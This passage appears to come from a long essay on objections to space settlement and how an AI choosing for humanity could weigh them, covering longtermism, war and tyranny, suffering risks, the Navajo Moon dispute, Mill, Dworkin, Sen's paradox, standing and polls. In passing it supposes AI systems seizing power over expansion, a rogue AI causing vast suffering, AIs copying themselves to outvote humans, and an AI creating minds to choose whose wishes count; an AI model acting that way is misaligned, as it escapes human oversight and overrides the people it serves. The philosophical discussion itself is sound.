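Several writers object less to growth itself than to the philosophy that justifies unlimited expansion. Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go well is a key moral priority, or, in a stronger version, the most important one. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, an essay on the website of the philosopher Rupert Read, attacks the version in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Its example is a world of 100 people, each with a happiness level of 100, which makes a total of 10,000. Doubling everyone's happiness would raise the total to 20,000. Adding 20,000 people with a happiness level of 1 instead would raise it to 30,000, so anyone who wants the largest total has to prefer adding the barely happy people.

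Derek Parfit named this implication of totalism the Repugnant Conclusion. In *[To] the last [be] human*, Tabas (2023) argues that making the moral case for settling space means embracing it. He says the case would hold even if all future people lived the worst lives imaginable, which goes too far, because a totalist counts a life that is worse than nothing as a loss. But he is right that, for a totalist, a larger population could outweigh a large fall in quality of life. Tabas quotes MacAskill's reply that the conclusion "is not quite so repugnant as it first seems". A totalist can also reply that nobody has to choose the crowded future, because a civilisation with the energy of whole stars could have many people who all live well.

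Tabas's better question is whether people in an expansionist future would live well. Christopher Mason, a scientist who studied the astronaut Scott Kelly after his year in orbit, thinks that travellers to Mars will need biological protections engineered into their bodies. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist, imagines swarms of microscopic robots carrying uploaded minds. Tabas doubts that anyone really wants to become such a swarm, while Bostrom expects that enhanced minds would enjoy deeper humour, beauty and joy. Nobody has lived such a life, so there isn't much evidence for either view. Tabas does not oppose all space settlement, but he asks its supporters to show that it would give good lives to a finite number of mortal, recognisably human people. An AI could try to show this.

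Becker's objections are more practical. According to Undark's *Book Review*, he considers Mars uninhabitable because of its radiation, low gravity, lack of air and poisonous soil, and he suspects billionaires of planning to escape problems they should help solve. He also wants ordinary people to have more say. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, argues that Becker contradicts himself by calling settlement impossible while warning that it will take money from worthier causes. This argument fails because people can waste a lot of money attempting the impossible. Ćirković is more persuasive when he says that Becker judges all future settlements by present plans. A colony that needs supplies from Earth at first might later do without them.

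In *Earth vs. Futurism* (2022), Read complains that longtermism distracts people from climate change. The essay on his website adds that attempts to control nature have repeatedly backfired. Better knowledge would weaken this argument, as it would the similar warning about intervening in ecosystems, so the argument is more a reason to delay expansion than to rule it out forever.

### War and tyranny

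The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make human extinction more likely. He approves of satellites that monitor the weather or help prevent nuclear war, but objects to colonies and to exploiting resources in space. Kenneth Roy, a retired engineer who favours settlement, sets out Deudney's reasons in a critical review. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it. A country that controlled Earth's orbit could threaten every other country, and might become a world government with no outside rival to restrain it. Settlements would depend on fragile life-support systems, so their leaders might watch and control everyone inside. Isolated settlements might also develop into different species and fight one another.

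Roy replies that missiles can reach their targets without orbital weapons, and that people will develop dangerous technologies such as advanced AI whether or not they settle space. Both points are fair, but neither addresses the worry about asteroids, which arises only because people would be able to move them. Roy also worries that a space shuttle travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would be a "planet killer", which is an exaggeration. A 100-tonne craft at that speed would carry about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ joules, the energy of about 200 of the largest nuclear bombs ever tested, but thousands of times less than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. It would still be a terrible weapon, and a civilisation that travelled between stars would have many such craft.

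The philosopher Émile Torres reached a similar conclusion in 2018. Ćirković reconstructs Torres's argument in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*.

1. Space colonisation will necessarily produce great diversity among humanity's descendants.
2. Diversity inescapably leads to war and suffering.
3. War and suffering are clearly undesirable.
4. Therefore space colonisation is clearly undesirable.

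Ćirković disputes the second premise. He argues that invaders would need years or centuries to reach another star, which gives defenders an enormous advantage, and that they could take any of billions of undefended stars instead. He also dismisses galaxy-destroying weapons, since pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take all the energy in more than 3,000 suns' worth of matter. But Torres's settlers fight largely out of fear, so having other stars to take would not reassure them. And an attacker who wanted to remove a rival would only have to destroy a few inhabited planets.

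Ćirković also objects that the argument proves too much. Technology will also make people on Earth more diverse, so anyone who accepts the second premise would have to suppress diversity there as well. He finds this repugnant, and many people would agree. Torres could weaken the premise to say that diversity is dangerous only when it comes with distance and powerful weapons, but then the argument would no longer rule out every colony.

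An AI that directed the expansion might prevent wars by controlling what each settlement could build, but it would then hold the kind of unchecked power that Deudney fears. Roy suggests that distant colonies could restrain a tyrannical government on Earth, but they would have to be strong enough to threaten it. Precautions against either war or tyranny therefore tend to increase the risk of the other. Limited arms control, with inspectors who answer to many settlements, might reduce both risks, but nobody has shown that it would work across interstellar distances.

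### More space, more suffering

Brian Tomasik, a researcher who prioritises reducing suffering, puts the chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 per cent. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), he suggests that settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, run detailed simulations of animals and people that can feel pain, or use computer programs that suffer while doing useful work. Colonists could in principle rescue suffering creatures on other worlds, but nobody has found any. Life on a planet also uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured the rest could create far more suffering than it relieved.

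The 70 per cent figure is Tomasik's personal judgment and refers only to suffering. Someone who gives happiness equal weight could accept it and still support expansion, because happiness might increase more than suffering does. The objection is therefore strongest for people who think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness.

One reply is that aliens might settle the same stars and treat their inhabitants worse, which Ćirković thinks should worry anyone who wants to prevent suffering. In Tomasik's example, aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering, and humans who stayed in control would cause half a unit. But there is a 50 per cent chance that humans lose control of the expansion, perhaps to a rogue AI that causes as much suffering as the aliens. Human expansion therefore causes 0.75 units on average. If humans stay at home, the average is 1 unit multiplied by the chance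 that aliens come. So expansion reduces suffering only if that chance is above 75 per cent, which Tomasik finds hard to believe. A reliably aligned AI would lower the threshold to 50 per cent, which would weaken Tomasik's objection without removing it. Tomasik would rather compromise with expanders than fight them.

### People who never exist

Read thinks it is absurd to say that choosing not to create vast numbers of people is as bad as destroying the conditions our descendants will need. This is close to the person-affecting view, on which people who are never born lose nothing. That view removes the main reason for filling the galaxy without giving a reason against it, so someone who holds it may be happy for an AI to settle other stars as long as living people benefit, or at least aren't harmed.

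One reason against expansion is the asymmetry that creating a miserable person wrongs that person, while failing to create a happy one wrongs nobody. Imagine a colony of 1,000 people, of whom 999 have good lives and one has a life worse than nothing. A totalist would probably see a large gain. Someone who accepts the asymmetry sees one serious wrong and no gain to offset it, except any benefit to people who would exist anyway. The difficulty is that the same reasoning counts against having children on Earth, since any child might be miserable.

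Parfit raised another problem, which affects Read's position in particular. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations, different people would exist if we ignored climate change than if we prevented it. If the people born into the polluted world had lives worth living, they could not complain that pollution had made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. The best answer is probably that we owe a decent world to whoever comes after us. This duty protects our descendants without requiring us to have as many of them as possible.

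### The Moon as a sacred place

Some people object to expansion on religious grounds. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis prayed that humans would never escape from Earth and spread their iniquity elsewhere. Others object because they consider the destination sacred, and a recent dispute over the Moon shows how governments and companies treat that objection.

In December 2023 Buu Nygren, the president of the Navajo Nation, asked NASA and the US Department of Transportation to delay the launch of Peregrine, a private lunar lander. It was carrying cremated human remains for two companies that offer memorials in space, Celestis and Elysium Space. Nygren wrote that the Moon is sacred in Navajo culture and that leaving remains there would desecrate it. The Navajo had made the same objection in the late 1990s, after NASA's Lunar Prospector carried some of the ashes of the geologist Eugene Shoemaker.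 NASA apologised at the time and promised to consult them before doing anything similar.

This time NASA answered that it had bought space on a commercial flight and did not control what other customers sent. Celestis denied that a memorial was a desecration and said that religious beliefs should not decide what people do in space. Officials met Navajo representatives a few days before the launch, and the rocket left on 8 January 2024 with the remains on board. They never reached the Moon, but only because Peregrine soon began to leak propellant and could not land. It burned up over the Pacific ten days after launch.

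The Navajo request was much narrower than a demand to leave space alone. Removing a few containers would have met the immediate complaint without stopping the mission. But refusing the remains would have disappointed families for whom a memorial on the Moon had deep meaning. An AI would have to decide whether a wish to keep a place free of remains should outweigh a wish to put them there, and it could not settle this by calling one side religious and the other practical.

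The case also shows that a promise to consult is a weak protection. NASA's earlier assurance did not bind private companies, and no rule required the officials who listened to the Navajo to stop the launch. Money would have been a poor substitute for stopping it, because someone who considers an act a desecration may see payment for it as an insult.

### What would satisfy each objector

Many people hold several of these reasons at once, so an offer that addresses one may leave them opposed for another. For example, arms control alone will not satisfy someone who fears war and also considers the Moon sacred. The table separates the reasons and adds the strictest position from environmental ethics for comparison. Its last column describes people who would refuse any offer that still allowed expansion.

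| Reason for objecting | New fact that would answer it | Offer that might satisfy | Who would still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth damages Earth | Damage falls fast enough while economies grow | Industry in space, with firm caps on Earth | People who expect every cap to fail |
| The rich take most of the gains | New wealth reaches poor people | Shared ownership of resources in space | People who reject any ownership of space |
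| Enough is better than more | None, since the claim is ethical | Freedom for each society to set its own limits | People who want everyone to stop at enough |
| Life in space would be bad | Settlers live well over several generations | Small trials before large settlements | People who value only life on Earth |
| Settlement will fail and waste money | A colony survives without supplies from Earth | Private funding and a public vote | Few people, if the colony succeeds |
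| Expansion leads to war or tyranny | Defence is much easier than attack, even for free settlements | Arms control that no single power runs | People who trust no government or AI to enforce it |
| Expansion multiplies suffering | Expansion would prevent more suffering than it causes | Strict limits on creating beings that can suffer | People who think no amount of happiness justifies any risk of extreme suffering |
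| People who never exist lose nothing | None needed, since this only removes a reason to expand | Safety and benefits for people who will exist anyway | People who also think that creating anyone is wrong |
| A place is sacred | Usually none | Keeping the offending act away from that place | People who hold the whole sky sacred |
| All lifeless nature should stay unaltered | None, since the claim is ethical | None | Everyone who holds this view strictly |

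## Sorting claims: to be left alone, to keep a place, to bind everyone

Two people can reject expansion for the same reason but ask for different things. Suppose both consider the Moon sacred. One refuses to go there, while the other wants nobody to go. Their restraint claims differ in reach, meaning whether they cover only the claimant's own life, a particular place, or everyone everywhere. A designer can find a claim's reach by asking who would have to change their behaviour, and where, to satisfy it fully.

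A village that wants no AI asks mainly for control over its own life. AI would not run its clinic, teach its children or plan its harvests, and outsiders would have to do little more than keep their delivery drones away. A people who want their land and sky unchanged ask for more. Outsiders must keep their mines off the land, and the claim to the sky restricts many more people, because satellites cross everyone's sky and a Dyson swarm could hide the star it surrounds from the whole Earth. A group that wants no one to settle any galaxy asks all people, now and in the future, to give up settling places the group will never visit.

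A claim about a place everyone shares can still be modest. The Navajo request, for instance, concerned only human remains on the Moon. Designers should therefore record what each claim forbids as well as where it applies.

### Mill and the village

The classic liberal defence of the village comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). According to Mill's harm principle, a community may use power over its members against their will only "to prevent harm to others". Others may argue with them, persuade them or entreat them, but not compel them for their own good. If villagers who refuse AI are making themselves poorer and sicker, that is a reason for an AI to offer them medicine, but not to force it on them. Mill extends the same freedom to groups of adults, provided that nobody has forced or deceived the members. An AI would therefore have to make sure villagers could leave. Children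 are a harder case, because Mill leaves them out of the principle and says that others must protect them.

An expansionist AI could misuse two of Mill's qualifications. He exempted "backward states of society", where he thought a despot could legitimately rule to improve people. An AI far more capable than any human might put all of humanity in that category. Mill also held that people can harm others by doing nothing, and that society may make them bear a fair share of the common defence. The village might therefore have a duty to help deflect asteroids. A totalist could add that the villagers harm future people by refusing to help settle the galaxy. But Mill would punish inaction only in clear and grave cases, and it is doubtful whether failing to create someone harms them at all.

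Mill's harm principle counts against the group that wants no galaxy settled, because it lets settlers who harm nobody do as they like, even if others consider their conduct "foolish, perverse, or wrong". Having many supporters does not help the group either, because Mill considers a shared feeling without reasons "only many people's liking instead of one". Mill himself questioned growth, asking in *The Principles of Political Economy* what goal industrial progress was leading to. But a person can have such doubts and still deny that they entitle anyone to stop other people.

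Objectors might reply that settlement does harm them, because the thought of a strip-mined Mars causes them real grief. The economist Amartya Sen (1971) addressed a similar idea when replying to critics of his article *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. They had argued that there is no general presumption in favour of individual choice when a choice affects other people's welfare. Sen answered that such a liberalism would defend a person's freedom only as long as nobody objected, and called it an "empty box". The same reasoning protects the village, because if distress were enough to override a choice, expanders who found the villagers' poverty upsetting could justify abolishing their way of life.

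### Preferences about other people's lives

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin reached a similar conclusion, that a fair procedure should count only personal preferences, not external ones. As Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, a personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, while an external preference is about which goods and opportunities other people should have. A white applicant who supports a law school that excludes black students because this improves his own chances has a personal preference. If he supports it because he despises black people, his preference is external.

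Dworkin's reason is that adding up preferences appeals to us because it treats everyone's wishes as equally important. Suppose ten people want to live around a distant star that nobody else wants to use, and fifteen others disapprove. If the AI counts everyone's preferences, the ten lose. Their chances then depend on what others think of their way of life as well as on how much others want for themselves, which Dworkin calls a form of double counting.

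Ignoring external preferences can also protect people who reject expansion. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a prejudiced majority who dislike the mere presence of a small minority, and observed that a utilitarian calculation might favour removing the minority. Suppose 500 villagers would each lose 1,000 units of wellbeing if they had to accept AI, and a billion outsiders would each gain a thousandth of a unit from no longer thinking about the village. The outsiders would gain a million units in total, twice what the villagers would lose.

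H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting is circular, but still excludes external preferences because imposing one's moral views on others denies them equal concern and respect. This argument is stronger against the racist applicant than against a cosmic preserver, who may bear settlers no ill will and would accept the same restriction.

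Chang also corrects Dworkin, who would ignore even people's preferences about their own lives if these came from moral or political beliefs. A planner who followed Dworkin would see no benefit in the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and might try to make them recycle less. Chang would count such preferences as long as they concern the person's own life. An AI should therefore respect the villagers' refusal even if they believe everyone ought to live as they do.

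Chang applies the same reasoning to people who object to pornography and do not want to encounter it in public, since they can appeal to the kind of experience they want for themselves. A wish to see an unaltered night sky is personal in the same way, while a wish that a galaxy one will never see should stay empty is external. This boundary depends on what counts as a "good", which Dworkin does not specify. If having one's moral wishes fulfilled is a good, every external preference becomes personal. Chang suggests Dworkin must have had something narrower in mind, perhaps only a person's own sensory or physical experiences.

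### Sen's paradox with two star systems

Letting people decide their own affairs can conflict with the Pareto principle, which seems just as harmless and holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Sen (1970) proved that this can happen even if people control only private matters, such as the colour of their walls or whether they sleep on their back or belly.

Suppose a restrainer and a settler each own one star system, and an AI has three options:

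- **a:** develop only the restrainer's system
- **b:** develop only the settler's system
- **c:** develop neither

The restrainer most wants both systems left alone (c). If the AI has to develop one, he would rather it were his own (a) than the settler's (b), because he can limit the damage there. The settler wants development, so leaving both systems alone (c) is her last choice. She prefers developing the restrainer's system (a) to developing her own (b), because she would most enjoy seeing him give up his scruples. Each decides whether their own system is developed, and the AI follows any preference they share.

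| Comparison | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a or c | The restrainer, because only his system differs | c beats a |
| b or c | The settler, because only her system differs | b beats c |
| a or b | Both, because they agree | a beats b |

So a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Whatever the AI chooses, another option beats it. Adding a fourth option, developing both systems, would not help if the settler ranked it first and the restrainer ranked it last, because b would still beat it through the restrainer's right over his own system.

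In a lecture, Geist (2009) emphasises that Sen's proof requires very little liberty, since two people each need the final say over only one pair of options. No rule that gives them this and also follows unanimous preferences can produce a best option for every possible set of rankings. An AI cannot count on solving the problem by letting people describe the options in their own terms, such as "desecration" for the restrainer and "a new garden" for the settler. According to the science website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can arise even then.

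Most proposed solutions lead to b. Robert Nozick treats rights as limits on what society may choose, so the restrainer leaves his system alone, the settler develops hers, and society ranks only what their decisions leave open. Sen would sometimes set aside the Pareto principle when a unanimous preference comes from meddling in other people's affairs. Without that principle, b beats c and c beats a, so b wins. Counting only personal preferences also leads to b, because neither owner then has a say over the other's system. The drawback is that both owners would have preferred a to b.

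Allan Gibbard's solution is to let people give up their rights by agreement. The restrainer promises to develop his own system if the settler leaves hers alone, and both get outcome a. Sen objected that such contracts are hard to enforce. In his example, a prude agrees to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover* so that someone lewd will not, but he might never open the book. An AI could probably enforce the agreement, but the restrainer would then have a mine in his own system. Chang thinks this is the restrainer's decision, and that forbidding the bargain would be paternalistic. If the restrainer could not bear to build the mine, he would rank a last. The two would then no longer agree that a is better than b, and the AI could choose b without contradiction.

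The restrainer most wants both star systems left alone. None of these solutions achieves that, because the example gives the settler a system of her own.

### Does expansion bind everyone too?

Objectors can agree with liberals about private affairs but deny that settling a galaxy is one. Nobody owns the stars yet, and anyone who takes one leaves fewer for everyone else. In this respect, a settler is more like a trawler owner emptying a shared fishing ground than someone painting their own walls.

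Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), argue that common ownership would be a mistake because it weakens the incentive to put resources to good use, and that dividing resources into very small shares lets a few people hold up everyone else. They prefer clear, medium-sized property rights, even if these go to whoever arrives first, because trade later moves resources to the people who value them most. Standard Oil, for example, had an enormous early advantage but does not dominate the market today. This is a reasonable argument about how to use stars efficiently, but preservers dispute whether people should use them at all. People who want a star left unvisited cannot claim it under a rule that gives it to whoever arrives first. They could buy it later if they had enough money, but by then its owner might have altered what they wanted to keep.

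Irreversibility strengthens the objectors' complaint. Goldstein and Salib defend democracy partly because it makes every policy provisional, so that losers accept defeat in the hope of winning next time. People who lose a vote on settling Mars have no such hope once settlers have transformed the planet. Goldstein and Salib quote MacAskill's view that humanity should be willing to reflect for centuries before "spreading across the stars", but they worry that enforcing such a pause would mean banning ordinary economic growth. They also note that delay causes irreversible losses, because more of the cosmos moves out of reach every year. But those losses are of distant galaxies, so they give no reason to hurry to Mars.

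A change to the night sky would be an externality, meaning an effect on people who took no part in the decision. Goldstein and Salib regard externalities as failures of bargaining, and argue that they almost never affect everyone everywhere. Missing stars would affect everyone on Earth who looks up, so objectors have a good case, but it covers very little of space. People can see only about 9,000 stars without a telescope, or roughly one in a billion of the stars in Bostrom's supercluster. An AI could spare all of them and barely limit expansion. Preserving the faint band of the Milky Way would mean sparing many more, because its light comes from vast numbers of stars too dim to see separately, but nobody's view depends on the stars of the remotest galaxies.

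The objectors' best reply to Dworkin is that the totalist's wish for a full universe is also an external preference. Someone who wants to live on Mars has a personal preference, but a totalist who wants 10²³ strangers to live around other stars will not enjoy any of those lives. If an AI ignores the cosmic preservers because their wishes concern other people's lives, it has to ignore the totalist for the same reason.

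Suppose that five of the fifty-five expanders in the invented population want to live in space themselves, while the other fifty want a full universe on principle. An AI that counted only personal preferences might find thirty people who want to live on an unspoiled Earth and five who want homes elsewhere, but no preferences about the remaining stars. A commenter on *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, points out that the Milky Way has enough stars to give everyone alive a solar system each, and estimates that our galaxy holds less than a billionth of the stars humanity could reach. If that is roughly right, external preferences are nearly all an AI can use to decide what happens to the universe, unless it also counts the wishes of people who do not yet exist.

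Expanders could reply that they need only the freedom to found colonies at their own expense, just as environmentalists are free to recycle, and don't need the AI to count their wishes. But recyclers use their own time and rubbish, while colonies would use resources that nobody owns. The reply works only if freedom includes taking those resources, which the objectors deny. The harm principle does not settle this, because we have to know what belongs to whom before we can say whether a settler has taken something from others.

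### Are objectors like opponents of new housing?

*Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* compares some opponents of a large future to NIMBYs ("not in my back yard"), residents who oppose new homes near their own. Cosmic NIMBYs try to bring about a smaller future because they expect a less crowded universe to be better for people who already exist, including themselves. In both cases, a small group with political power shuts out a larger group who would benefit greatly. The essay argues that the cosmic case is worse because would-be home buyers and developers have some influence, while the people who would live in a larger future have none, since they do not exist yet.

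But that is also the analogy's main weakness. A family that cannot find a flat has to live somewhere worse, whereas on the person-affecting view, cosmic NIMBYs exclude nobody. The essay instead assumes totalism and treats a happy life as a benefit to the person created.

The NIMBY analogy also doesn't fit the motives of cosmic preservers, who aren't worried that a settlement in another galaxy will bring them noise or crowded parks. The essay treats the wish to keep space wild as a separate possible reason for a smaller future. Home preservers are more like NIMBYs, since they want to protect the place where they live, but their opposition would do far less damage. Local opposition can stop a city from growing because most places where people want to build already have residents who object. Other planets have no residents, so protecting Earth leaves nearly every other site available.

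As the analogy suggests, living people will make the decision and may favour themselves, but this is also true of people who want to expand. Investors who hope to profit from a colony cannot speak for the people who will be born there, some of whom may have bad lives. The essay also concedes that a decision to stay small need not be final, because later generations could still expand. It says this decision would waste the opportunity gradually, whereas extinction would end it at once.

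### Which grade of deference each claim supports

The table compares what each claim can justify on liberal premises and on the objectors' premises that space is common property and that settling it is irreversible. Strict totalists accept neither set of premises and would judge every claim by how much total welfare would be lost by honoring it. Leaving a village alone would lose very little.

| What the claim covers | On liberal premises | On the objectors' premises |
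|---|---|---|
| The claimants' own lives | Exemption | Exemption |
| Land where they live | A reserve | A reserve |
| The sky they see | Limits on visible changes | A reserve that includes the visible stars |
| A distant place, such as Mars | Being counted at most, unless they own it | A reserve, because nobody else has a better right to it |
| Everyone everywhere | Being counted, if totalists' wishes also count | A share left unsettled, and perhaps a delay |

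The claim to be left alone is the safest for a designer to accept, because people can support it without agreeing about property, totalism or the value of lifeless planets. The claim to keep a place is nearly as safe, as long as the people making it live there and do not use it to control neighbours who disagree with them. The two sides disagree most about places where nobody lives.

Common ownership does not justify a permanent veto. If a hundred people own a pasture together and fifteen of them want no animals on it, the fifteen can reasonably object when the others take all of it for grazing, but not insist that nobody graze there, because they would then be deciding the use of the whole pasture. Cosmic preservers who want every galaxy left alone need a stronger premise, such as the claim that lifeless worlds have a value that nobody may destroy. If that premise is true, settlement would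 be wrong even if only one person objected.

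## Whose values count, and whether to take them as stated

Unlike a shared pasture, the universe has no established list of owners who can argue over how to use it. Designers have to make two of Baum's three decisions, standing (whose values count) and measurement (how those values are identified), before they can apply any voting rule. Those two decisions can settle the dispute over expansion before anyone votes.

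### Living people

Most proposals give standing to humanity, which usually means everyone alive now, but designers must still decide whether to exclude anyone. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and elections exclude children because they supposedly lack the judgment to vote. Baum thinks that excluding them may not matter much if their parents have standing, since parents care about their children's prospects. This argument is weaker for a decision about settling Mars, because today's children will live with the result for longer than their parents and may disagree with them about it. Excluding people whom designers consider dangerous or mad is riskier, since ideas of madness have changed greatly over the centuries. Under such a rule, a designer who regarded opposition to all settlement as madness could exclude the cosmic preservers.

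Small changes in who is counted can reverse the result. In the invented population, 55 expanders outnumber 45 preservers of both kinds, so total conversion wins a two-way contest against keeping Earth, but it would lose if there were eleven more home preservers. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, gives a historical reason why such people may be missing. Indigenous peoples tend to place more intrinsic value on nonhuman nature and on future generations, and genocide has left far fewer of them alive, so counting only the survivors rewards the killers. Correcting for this would be difficult, because imported diseases also killed many people, and the missing descendants might have disagreed with one another about Mars.

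### People who would exist only if humans settle space

Some future people will live on Earth whatever the AI does about space, even if its decision affects who they are. Baum warns that an AI that ignored them could let the present generation use up resources and leave later ones with the damage. Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years, so these people could greatly outnumber us. Giving them standing would strengthen the case against wrecking Earth and against any irreversible choice they might regret, possibly including transforming Mars or letting distant galaxies become unreachable.

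People who would exist only if the AI settles space are a much harder case. On Bostrom's more cautious estimate, there could be ten trillion of them for each person alive today. If they have standing and most would be glad to exist, expansion wins no matter how many people alive today oppose it.

1. A fair procedure counts everyone whom its decision affects.
2. A decision about settling space affects the people who would live there, because it determines whether they exist.
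3. Therefore a fair procedure counts them.

Someone who holds a person-affecting view will reject the second premise. But even a totalist should hesitate over the conclusion, because the same reasoning gives standing to every other population the AI could create. Moret warns in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that an AI that tried to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted could in effect choose whose wishes count, by creating vast numbers of digital minds with simple wishes, satisfying those, and disregarding everyone else. A totalist also doesn't need possible people to have votes, since living expanders can already vote to create them.

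Baum describes a similar problem with posthumans, people radically changed by technology. In a 2016 poll, most Americans opposed a range of technologies for enhancing humans. An AI that counted only humans' values might therefore never create posthumans, whereas one that also counted posthumans' values might, so neither choice is neutral.

Moret proposes counting only beings that currently exist and adding new ones as they come into existence. The existing beings decide whom to create, knowing that the newcomers will count. This stops the AI from choosing whose values it counts, but expanders could still do so. Suppose the AI permits a trial colony of 50 new people, all of whom favour expansion. Expanders then make up 105 of 150 people, or 70 per cent, up from 55 per cent. If the colony grows to 900, they make up 955 of 1,000, and the cosmic preservers fall from 15 per cent to 1.5 per cent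 without anyone changing their mind.

Cosmic preservers would therefore have a reason to oppose even a small trial they could otherwise tolerate. One remedy is to give colonists full control over their own colony but no additional votes on unsettled worlds. That treats them less than equally, but it removes the incentive to create people for their votes. The incentive would be even stronger with AIs because, as Baum notes, they could copy themselves until they outvoted everyone. He adds that denying them a vote for this reason would resemble apartheid, in which a white minority disenfranchised South Africa's black majority.

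### Animals

Moret would give standing to every being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient, including animals and digital minds. He compares leaving them out to building an AI that follows only men's considered wishes. Such an AI might treat women well if men, on reflection, cared enough about them, but nobody would accept that risk if they could include women directly. Moret thinks relying on humans to care about animals is even riskier, given how people treat animals in factory farms.

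This would change the verdict on expansion, though not always in the preservers' favour. As in the debate about wild animals, it would count against spreading wildlife through space but give no reason to spare a lifeless planet. Because Moret counts future animals only once they exist, the AI might allow a settlement that creates suffering creatures and begin to help them only afterwards. He expects that counting animals' wishes would prevent suffering on an astronomical scale.

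Finding out what animals want is a bigger difficulty. Moret proposes modelling each animal's mind and working out what it would want if it could think better, but he admits that nobody knows what a squirrel would prefer after such improvement. A squirrel has no opinion about Mars, and if the AI enhanced the model enough to form one, the opinion might come mostly from the enhancement. Animals' wishes may also conflict, since a fox may want to hunt. Moret replies that the wish to avoid intense suffering is probably the strongest any being can have, so the victims' wishes would prevail. But if that wish largely decides the outcome, a designer could count animals' interest in not suffering and leave out their opinions about everything else.

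Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to implement his proposal. An AI designed to value digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then fail to recognise their suffering. People who want a scheme for humans only might also resist the proposal so strongly that animals end up worse off.

### Ecosystems and lifeless worlds

A forest or a planet has no brain to model, so somebody has to speak for it. Baum calls this measurement by proxy and compares it to a voter who cannot attend a meeting and asks a trusted associate to vote for them. The comparison fails for Mars, which has no views for a proxy to get right or wrong. Rolston would probably ask for the most remarkable parts of Mars to be left alone, while McKay might ask for a warmer climate if the planet has microbes. There is no way to check which of them represents Mars better, so whoever appoints the proxy largely decides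 which preferences are attributed to it.

The number of votes matters as much as the choice of proxy. If every lifeless world had one vote and cosmic preservers cast those votes, restraint would win as automatically as expansion does when possible people vote. A fixed block of votes would avoid this. If the invented population gained 20 votes on nature's behalf, all cast by cosmic preservers, preservers of both kinds would outvote expanders 65 to 55. But somebody has to choose the size of the block, and with nine votes or fewer, the expanders would keep their lead.

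Such a block also gives some people extra influence because they hold a particular view, which is hard to defend as fair representation. It is easier to defend if lifeless worlds have value of their own, but the two sides disagree about whether they do. Proxies may be more useful as expert witnesses, who can explain what a plan would do to a forest or a canyon before people vote on it.

### What surveys show

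Living people can at least answer survey questions. The table gives results from CBS News (2025), YouGov's *Americans' favorite planet*, Ipsos' *Americans express pride in U.S. space program* (2026) and Pew Research Center (2023).

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | 2,394 US adults, June 2025 | "Would you favor or oppose the United States sending astronauts to explore Mars?" | Favour 65%, oppose 35% |
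| YouGov | 1,105 US adult citizens, April 2026 | Whether they favour the US sending astronauts to Mars | Favour 52%, oppose 19%, not sure 29% |
| YouGov | The same people | Whether a colony on the Moon is a good or bad idea | Good 26%, bad 35%, not sure 39% |
| Ipsos | 1,021 US adults, April 2026 | Whether it is important for the US to land astronauts on Mars | Important 59% |
| Pew Research Center | 10,329 US adults, May–June 2023 | Whether people will build long-term colonies on other planets within 50 years | Will 34%, will not 64% |

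The question about a Moon colony comes closest to the dispute over expansion. More people called it a bad idea than a good one, but the largest group was unsure. Thirty-seven per cent of men approved, compared with 15 per cent of women. Results on the two Mars questions may depend on the answers available. YouGov, which reported "not sure" answers, found support 13 points lower and opposition 16 points lower than CBS News, which reported none. However, the polls were ten months apart, and YouGov's took place around the time of the Artemis II voyage to the Moon, so opinion may also have changed.

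Pew's question about colonies measures what people expect, which may differ from what they want. Their priorities for NASA are more informative. In the same survey, people ranked watching for dangerous asteroids highest, and relatively few made sending astronauts to the Moon or Mars a top priority. In the Ipsos poll, 90 per cent thought it important for NASA to monitor Earth's climate, weather and natural disasters.

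Krpan, Basso and colleagues report two online studies of 5,454 people in Britain and the United States in *Assessing public support for degrowth*. In the first study, 81 per cent of British participants and 73 per cent of Americans supported degrowth when they read a full description that didn't name it. When the same people saw only the word "degrowth", support was 26 and 28 per cent. In the second study, different groups saw different versions, and adding the name to the description reduced support by only 8 points in Britain and 4 in the United States. So most of the hostility to the name seems to disappear once people know what it means.

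But the description covered much more than growth. Hickel reports in *How popular is ecosocialist transformation?* that it also included universal public services, a public job guarantee and less purchasing power for the rich. Someone could support the package for those reasons without objecting to growth. Hickel and Kallis, who both advocate degrowth, were among the researchers. Resilience's *How popular are post-growth and post-capitalist ideas* (2023), a sympathetic list of polls, includes a survey in which 73 per cent of nearly 800 climate policy researchers supported post-growth positions. That figure combines supporters of degrowth with people who are indifferent to whether GDP grows.

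Evidence of what people think about enormous or digital populations is weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* includes the question "Do you want life spreading into the cosmos?", but anyone who visits the website can answer, so it does not measure public opinion. Behaviour gives a rough clue. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that the United States would have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Most parents evidently do not try to maximise the number of happy people. But raising children takes a great deal of time and money, so family size is weak evidence of whether they would welcome a galaxy full of people whom somebody else looked after.

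This evidence can't show how people would choose between settling ten trillion stars and leaving them alone, because nobody has faced that choice and the pollsters did not ask about it. Someone who calls a Moon colony a bad idea may only think it costs too much, which is not a restraint claim. All the polls of the general public are American except the British half of the degrowth research. The polls do not support the invented split of 55, 30 and 15, and an AI that had to act on them should treat a large part of the public as undecided.

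### What people would want if they knew more

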